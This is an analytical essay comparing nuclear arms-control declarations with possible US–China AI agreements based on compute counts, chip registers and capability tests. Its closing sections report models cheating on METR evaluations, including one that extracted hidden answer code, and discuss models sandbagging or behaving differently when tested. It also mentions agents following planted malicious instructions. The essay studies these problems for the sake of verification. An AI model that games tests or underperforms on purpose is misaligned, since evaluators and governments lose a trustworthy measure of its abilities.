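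The leaders do not even use the same basic figures. Trump told Fox News that the United States had 4,000 nuclear weapons and Russia 3,800. Lewis's *The 700 Club* (2026) gives the latest published American count as 3,748, in September 2023, and reports that the head of US Strategic Command put Russia at about 4,600 and China at more than 600. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Much of the difference between these totals depends on whether they include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

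Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons, proposes a simpler measure. Each president would pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did, and would publish a list of the types that count toward the limit. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492, so none of them would need to make cuts. Satellites could be used to check compliance.

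China's silos would be hard to count. Under New START, a launcher counted as deployed only if it held a missile. Lewis estimates that about 150 of China's silos are empty, but a satellite may not be able to tell whether a closed silo holds a missile. The old START rule would avoid this problem because it assumed that every working launcher held one. Under that rule, China would have about 642 deployed launchers, which is still below the cap, but the count would include missiles it had not yet installed and leave it little room to build more silos.

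A cap on launchers would not stop China from putting more warheads on each missile, so it could not prevent the change in the balance that worries Washington most. Lewis proposes the cap as a way to gain time for talks. It would be a shallow promise by the standard of Downs and his co-authors, but it might still help if it persuaded the three countries' planners not to order forces of more than 700 launchers.

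### Returns that nobody has to file

Most governments' experience of declaring weapons comes from voluntary schemes. In 1991 the UN General Assembly set up a register of conventional arms and asked every government to report each year how many tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons it had exported and imported. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

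| | Who has reported | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| UN arms register | More than 120 governments a year at its peak in the early 2000s, and about half as many or fewer in most years since the early 2010s | Compare the buyer's report with the seller's |
| Biological weapons declarations | A few dozen governments a year at first, and about half of more than 180 members in the early 2020s | No agreed means |
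| New START | Both parties, every six months from 2011 to 2022 | Inspections, notifications and satellites |

It is easier to keep two parties participating than 180, and many small countries that file nothing have little to declare. Politics has also affected reporting by large countries. China stopped reporting to the arms register in 1998 because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China considers part of its territory. China did not resume until 2007, after the United States had stopped listing those sales.

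Even a high rate of participation would be weak evidence that states were declaring honestly. The Soviet Union filed biological declarations from the first year, 1987, while tens of thousands of its people worked in a secret biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Western governments had already learned of it from scientists who defected, not from the annual declarations.

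Few people outside the field notice when a government fails to report to the arms register, but when Russia stopped sending New START data, the United States knew at once, protested and withheld its own. A regular exchange between two rivals thus lets each government tell clearly when the other has pulled out, but not whether the other is about to build more weapons or is angry about something else.

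### Did the numbers restrain anyone?

New START's first declarations suggest that, for Russia, the treaty mostly recorded existing restraint. In February 2011 Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, so it was below the treaty's limits on both before it had made any cuts. In 2009 it had even proposed a limit of 500 launchers. Old Soviet missiles were wearing out faster than Russia could replace them, and critics of the treaty said at the time that Russia's arsenal would shrink anyway.

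The United States did have to cut its forces, from 1,800 warheads to 1,550 and from 1,124 launchers and bombers to 800. But some of the reduction in launchers was bookkeeping. About 100 of them were silos that had stood empty since 2008 or earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the air force filled them with gravel to make them unusable. The navy also closed four missile tubes on each of its submarines, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work that could reopen them.

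The 2002 Moscow Treaty offers a rough comparison. It limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each, with no definitions, counting rules or inspections of its own. The United States counted bombs stored near its bombers and Russia counted none. Both countries still made large cuts, but each had information about the other's forces from START's inspections and data exchanges, which continued until December 2009.

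The INF Treaty is much better evidence that an agreement can cause restraint. Both countries destroyed modern missiles they had only recently deployed, and no budget or maintenance problem explains why they gave up the whole class together. The Washington treaty also stopped work on battleships already under construction. In both cases, the agreed limit caused the restraint. The data exchange let each government show that it was complying, but it would probably have had little effect without the agreement to limit weapons.

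Data can also influence military plans less visibly. The Federation of American Scientists says the United States and Russia both designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. It warns that without reliable figures, planners will prepare for the worst. The United States could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within months, and Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. The federation favours arms control and cannot show what planners would have done without a treaty. But it is plausible that they would arm more heavily without reliable figures, and this would resemble the missile build-up that followed Khrushchev's boasts.

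The two countries have now gone almost four years without exchanging data and ten months without a treaty. Neither is known to have greatly increased its deployed forces in that time. Their restraint may have lasted because each can still watch the other's silos and submarines from space and knows how quickly the other could respond. Large changes to a nuclear force take years to plan and build, so it is too early to tell how much the declarations contributed to that restraint.

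## Could computing power be the shared measure for AI?

Like missile silos, large AI data centres stay in one place and are big enough to see in satellite images. This helps explain why most proposals for an AI agreement would measure computing power, or compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for preferring compute to algorithms or data. Outsiders can detect the training of a large model because it takes buildings full of chips that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips. Compute can also be measured in fixed units and added up.

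Very few companies supply the chips, and a few own most of them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The parties to an agreement would therefore have few factories and owners to watch.

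### Three things to count

An agreement on compute could be based on training compute, chips or electricity. Training compute is the amount of computation a developer used to train a particular model. The number of chips a country holds indicates how much computing it could do in future, whether to train models or to run them. The electrical power its data centres use roughly indicates how many chips are running, and outsiders can often estimate it even if the country doesn't disclose it.

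These quantities can grow at different rates. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their total computing power doubled, because the newer chips are more powerful. A treaty that counted all chips equally would have missed part of that growth. Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work, but governments would argue about the conversion. A country with less efficient chips would want to count computing power, because a limit in megawatts would allow it less computing than its rival.

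### The arithmetic of a training run

A rule of thumb gives a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

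Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so this model is just over the threshold. If the developer stops at 8 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the threshold.

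We can infer almost nothing about danger from that difference. The two models are the same size, and one was trained on a fifth less text, a gap of 2 trillion tokens. They would probably perform much alike, and the choice of text could easily matter more than that gap. Training compute is more useful for comparing models when the difference in compute is large. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to match one trained in the same year with 10^26.

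The formula also needs counting rules. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the parties would have to agree to count only those. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an alternative method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days at 40% of their top speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35%, it is 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, so two honest estimates of the same run could fall on opposite sides of it.

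### The lines already in law

Several governments have attached legal duties to training compute:

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10^23 | Technical documents and a copyright policy | In force |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | Testing, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| President Biden's executive order | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
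| California | 10^26 | A published safety framework and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Similar, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European rules have the strongest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The American state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These laws may not last. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft bill in Congress would override state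 AI laws for three years.

Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The order is no longer in force, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that its threshold remains the reference point for most of the state bills, which makes it something like one of Schelling's focal points. But there are several round numbers to choose from. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that specified the amount of compute at which a ban on training should begin. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24 FLOP, another proposal at 10^25, and two at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest figure.

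The two governments that matter most here, the United States and China, have no binding threshold for computing power. The American federal government has had none since Trump revoked Biden's order, and the existing schemes that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists are all European, American or British.

The European threshold has already become a political question. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Their argument was fair, since independent experts also thought the number was out of date. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it.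 Rival states would probably find it harder to change a threshold than these allies, which share a legal system.

It is unclear how many models exceed each compute threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three came out in 2025, although Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. The list probably includes no newer models because developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate their compute. In a hardware review, Ansari finds that the European and American schemes rely on figures the companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

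### How to check a declaration

Governments checking each other's compute would have to follow new chips from the factory, find existing chips that nobody had declared, and see what the declared ones were doing. Ansari's hardware review rates twenty methods by how ready they are. These are some of the main ones:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Which chips are present | Usable now |
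| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Electricity data | Where large amounts of computing may be going on | Usable now, but only as a rough guide |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip, from factory to scrapyard | Needs engineering work |
| Signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work |
| Meters on the chip | How many operations it has done | Needs research |
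| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the declared run produced the model | Needs research |
| Joint digital approval | That all parties agreed before a run began | An idea only |

Verification methods usable now count chips and buildings well, but those that would confirm a figure for training compute are the least ready. Chips such as the H100 already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to convince a foreign government. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip methods would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

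Production records could limit how much a country can hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are counted in China's total but have no named owner, and about 3.4 million belong to others, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Finding out where chips are is much harder than finding out who owns them. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15% of all the chips.

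Satellites can help identify large data centres. Those that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for 10,000 H100s, need cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of their size. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are far more numerous and look much like other commercial buildings.

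The next table shows what sites of different sizes could do and how easy they are to find. The training times assume that H100s run at 40% of their top speed. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100s at one site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
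| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 40 years | Often not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months | Yes |

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To repeat it within a year, a country would need a very large site that would be hard to conceal. Satellites are therefore useful for checking a threshold near today's largest runs, but poor for checking the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because 1,000 chips could pass that limit in a month. Checking it would depend on chip registers and inspections. Deliberate concealment makes all this less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But they base the 10 MW figure on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

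### Inspectors in the laboratory

If the technology for checking training runs isn't ready, people could check them instead. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and visit data centres. AI companies already record much of this information for their own purposes, so inspections would need little new technology. Inspectors could also check rules that can't be checked by counting computing operations, such as a ban on letting AI systems carry out AI research by themselves.

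This plan faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets are leaking anyway, since employees change jobs and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. That may be true, but theft takes effort and yields only part of what a company knows, whereas their plan would regularly show a rival nearly all of it. The American government, which tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, does not act as if its lead were already lost. The plan would also need chip records and satellites to rule out laboratories hidden from inspectors.

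Engineers are trying to build checks that would reveal less. In one approach, a developer would save regular snapshots of a model during training, and a checker would then pick some stretches of the training, rerun them and compare the results. This resembles New START's inspections, in which inspectors chose a missile only after receiving the declaration. If both sides trusted the computers used for the rerun, the checker would not need to take away a copy of the model.

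*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the engineering firm Amodo, describes two early projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that reruns declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing has set up racks of H100s for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. These are sensible first steps, but a rack holds at most a few dozen chips, while the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

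### What the count leaves out

Even a perfectly verified figure for training compute would become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities each year, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it will be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. If it falls sixtyfold, it will be about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s at full speed could perform in eight hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require the owner of sixteen H100s to register them.

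Developers also use more and more compute after training. A model can produce better answers if it works through a problem at length or tries it many times. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that might need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that does more work on each question. None of the thresholds in that review counts the compute used after training, which can be large. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses as much compute on its first 30 trillion tokens of use as it did in training.

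Another gap comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but the count normally covers only the computing used to train the new model. If a Chinese company distilled an American model, China's declared figure could be accurate and still understate what the Chinese model could do, because it would leave out the computing used to train the American model.

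New York legislators tried to address this in an earlier version of the state's act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 probably prompted the clause, which they later dropped. CSIS suggests they saw that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois counts compute spent on material changes to an existing model as well as on the original training. That covers further training of the same model but doesn't measure how much a model has learned from somebody else's.

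Counting chips avoids some of these problems, but the number of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. In November it reported that the world's total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a country's six-month-old declaration would show only about 60% of its current capacity. Half-yearly figures were good enough under New START because the totals changed slowly.

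The same chips are also becoming more useful. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It had changed how it measures that capacity only nine days earlier, so specialists are still working out what the unit should be.

### Falling thresholds and total capacity

Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but it would be hard to schedule the cuts in advance because the rate of improvement is uncertain. Governments lowered their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in steps, and they could set those limits years ahead because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage every year. A schedule that cut the AI threshold threefold each year would be far too slow if methods improved sixtyfold, while a sixtyfold schedule would soon ban harmless work if progress were slow. A joint technical body could adjust the threshold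 as evidence came in, but each change would reopen the negotiation, and either side could block it.

Lower thresholds are also harder to check, because a violation would take fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other checks. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would still work, though at greater cost. This is a reason to start a register early, while most of the chips are in a few large data centres. The draft treaty's limits on research could slow the improvement in methods, but they are much harder to verify than the number of chips.

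The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk based on its capabilities. EU researchers have also proposed counting how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Under these measures, compute is a first filter to pick out models for closer study. This is a reasonable use of a rough indicator, but it relies on a regulator whose judgement companies have to accept, and no such regulator covers both the United States and China.

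Counting a country's total capacity would deal with more of the gaps. Training, distillation and long runs of reasoning all use chips, so a limit on chips would restrain them all without anyone having to tell them apart. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses of a finished model require a lot of computing, they may take place only in large data centres that are already monitored. However, a frontier model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster, so a limit on total capacity could slow the creation of dangerous models much better than it could contain an existing one.

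A limit on capacity would also affect hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. Negotiators would need a baseline, and American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. An equal limit for the United States and China would either force the United States to give up its lead or let China build up to the American level. A freeze would preserve the American lead, which China would have little reason to accept. A much smaller gap between baselines contributed to the failure of the Vienna talks on troop numbers.

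### Five questions for compute

The five questions give different answers for the three quantities:

| | Training compute | Chips held | Data-centre power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track what matters? | Roughly, among models of the same year | It shows what a country could do, but not what it is doing | Loosely |
| Can the other side check it? | Not without access to the developer's records | Largely, from production records and inspections | Yes, at large sites |
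| Can someone move it without changing the thing measured? | Yes, by distillation or more work after training | Less easily, if the count allows for better chips | Yes, with more efficient chips |
| What does disclosure give away? | How a company builds its models | Where a country's computing is | Little that satellites don't already show |
| What follows when it moves? | Legal duties in Europe and some American states | Nothing yet agreed | Nothing yet agreed |

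The number of chips each country holds would be the best starting point for the United States and China. It is the measure each could check with the least help from the other, and both would know its main faults, as with New START's rule for bombers. Training compute is more useful inside a country, where a regulator can demand records and look more closely at any model near the threshold.

Disclosing chips is less risky than disclosing code, but a register with addresses would also be a list of targets, and some proposals for enforcing AI limits include sabotaging data centres. Large commercial sites are already visible from space, so listing them would reveal little. But Barnett expects that governments may refuse to list the chips they hold at military sites, and a register without those chips would leave each side guessing about the computers it feared most.

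Existing laws are not a model for what should happen when a country passes the limit. Under European law, a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has to test it and write reports, and may be fined if it doesn't. No court could fine the United States or China for holding too many chips. The two countries would have to decide in advance what one could do if the other's total passed the limit, and allow enough time for an inspection to establish whether it had.

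## Could tests of what models can do be the shared measure?

Governments worry about computing power mainly because of what AI models might do with it, so testing what models can do would be more direct than measuring compute. A capability test could also identify a small model that had gained a dangerous ability with little training compute, which a compute limit would miss. But testers need a finished model, and the result depends heavily on how they test it.

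### From tasks to a number

A tester collects tasks with a clear way to tell success from failure, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tester gives the model instructions, tools, and software called a scaffold or harness, which passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The tester then runs the model on each task several times and calculates how often it succeeds.

Rival states using such tests would need to agree on how many attempts to allow and how to score them. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 20% of its attempts. It scores 20% if the rules allow one attempt, but 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if they allow ten independent attempts and count any success. The higher figure is more relevant to a company whose attackers can try as often as they like.

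It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it doesn't, because failure is harder to interpret than success. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have needed better tools or more time, or been unlucky. A model that succeeds at a task 39% of the time will still fail six attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage score means little unless you know how hard the tasks were. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

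As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity first attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

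Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon at 50% reliability is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The model has a 77% chance of success on tasks of 32 minutes and a 23% chance on tasks of eight and a half hours. At 80% reliability the horizon is only about 26 minutes, so two governments would have to agree on a level of reliability before they could agree on a horizon.

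These invented numbers are close to METR's result for GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. We therefore can't tell from its horizon whether it could do a particular task of that length.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
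|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November 2026 update, as described in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). It is based on a new set of longer tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the other figures. Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

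The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then actually be 5 hours or 28. As with China's coal figures, such an error would be a serious problem for a fixed limit but would matter little for a trend.

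The AI safety researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped draw attention to climate change. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Keeling Curve records a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

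### Tests that wear out

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 but acknowledged at the time that the newest models already failed relatively few of them (METR, 2026). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

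*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which added much longer tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This is understandable, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of one specialist's working time. The best models can already do tasks longer than 32 hours.

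ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, became obsolete even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. An AI treaty that named a particular test could be out of date before states ratified it.

### How the set-up changes the score

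GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Its American rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 79% on the standard set-up, so whether Astra is ahead depends on which result people quote. Both set-ups are defensible, since the standard one treats every model alike and the adapted one comes closer to what this model can do. Governments choosing between them would argue much as they did over carbon totals and carbon intensity.

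Test conditions also matter when measuring dangerous abilities. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The attack was easier than a real one in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. The result is strong evidence of ability, and the institute says it supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for the models, but it doesn't show how likely they are to succeed against a defended company.

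Scores can depend just as much on how testers treat cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its usual scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected runs made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

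### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Most tests use tasks that a computer can mark. In its November update, METR also included work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful enough to adopt, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated one model's evaluation designs as borderline acceptable, a year after rating every model clearly below the bar.

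*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons are far shorter in everyday work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, it puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated the longer figures from another index and did not compare the same tasks. But OpenAI also says its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

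An agreement about models' everyday usefulness would need different tests from one about their danger. A model that cannot plan a research programme may still be able to break into a network, a task where success is easy to recognise.

### Joint testing among friends

Friendly governments have already tried to test the same models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes.

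For the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta whose weights anyone can download. The tests covered the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to make up false information and its performance in several languages. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques engineers use to make a model run more cheaply, so two teams' results for the same model may not be fully comparable.

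The second exercise compared the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. People and an AI model both judged the answers. The safeguards and the AI judge's reliability both varied with the language and the type of harm. A literal translation could also miss what made a request harmful in another culture. The United States and China would have to decide which language's results counted and who would judge the answers.

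In 2025, a third exercise tested AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Because the methods were still new, the institutes concentrated on how to run such tests instead of comparing scores. These governments had no reason to suspect one another of bad faith. But rivals who got different results could easily mistake an honest difference in method for deception.

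### Who would hold the ruler?

The obvious American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five leading American developers let it test their models, but the arrangements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

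In autumn 2025 CAISI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. It also measured how often the models repeated what it called narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, a test that a Chinese evaluator would be unlikely to choose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The software developer Eric Hartford, one of the report's critics, objected that CAISI had found no malicious code or theft of data. The security results may well be right, but publishing them as a national victory made them less useful as a shared measure. The Asia Society analysis similarly calls CAISI indispensable to talks on testing but awkward as a diplomatic counterpart.

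China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together universities, laboratories and institutes linked to the state. Several of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. The Cyberspace Administration of China can require security assessments of AI services, although its main concern is online information. China Focus adds that foreign researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese partner is giving an independent view or the government's. Beijing could reasonably have the same doubt about CAISI's independence from the US government.

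The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. American evaluators can download many Chinese models without permission. Leading American models are mostly closed, so Chinese evaluators would need permission to test them thoroughly. According to the Asia Society analysis, Washington can easily read such a request as an attempt to gain access to American technology.

The American government is developing a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models its June 2026 executive order covers. Secrecy stops companies from training for the test and avoids revealing methods of attack. But China cannot accept a definition that it isn't allowed to see. The two governments could instead agree on the kinds of task, the tools and the number of attempts, and let each side choose the actual tasks at the last minute from a large pool, much as New START's inspectors chose which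 missiles to inspect. This would work less well for hacking, because a good pool of tasks would be useful to attackers.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Companies now want high scores because high scores attract customers and investors. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or on material so similar that the model's score rises much more than its ability. The usual remedy is to test models on fresh, secret tasks. If a high score triggered inspections or a pause, companies and governments would want low scores, and fresh tasks would do little to stop a model from scoring below its ability.

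The simplest way to keep a score low is to submit a weaker model. METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. Results can also arrive late, as when METR (2026) recorded its findings about an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but they did not become public until 9 November. Scores could reassure a government only if it knew which models existed. This is one reason to monitor chips and laboratories as well.

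A developer could also train a model to fail on certain subjects, or a model might recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in use. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review did find many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Relying on a developer's declarations falls short of verification, and a rival government would have less reason than METR to believe them.

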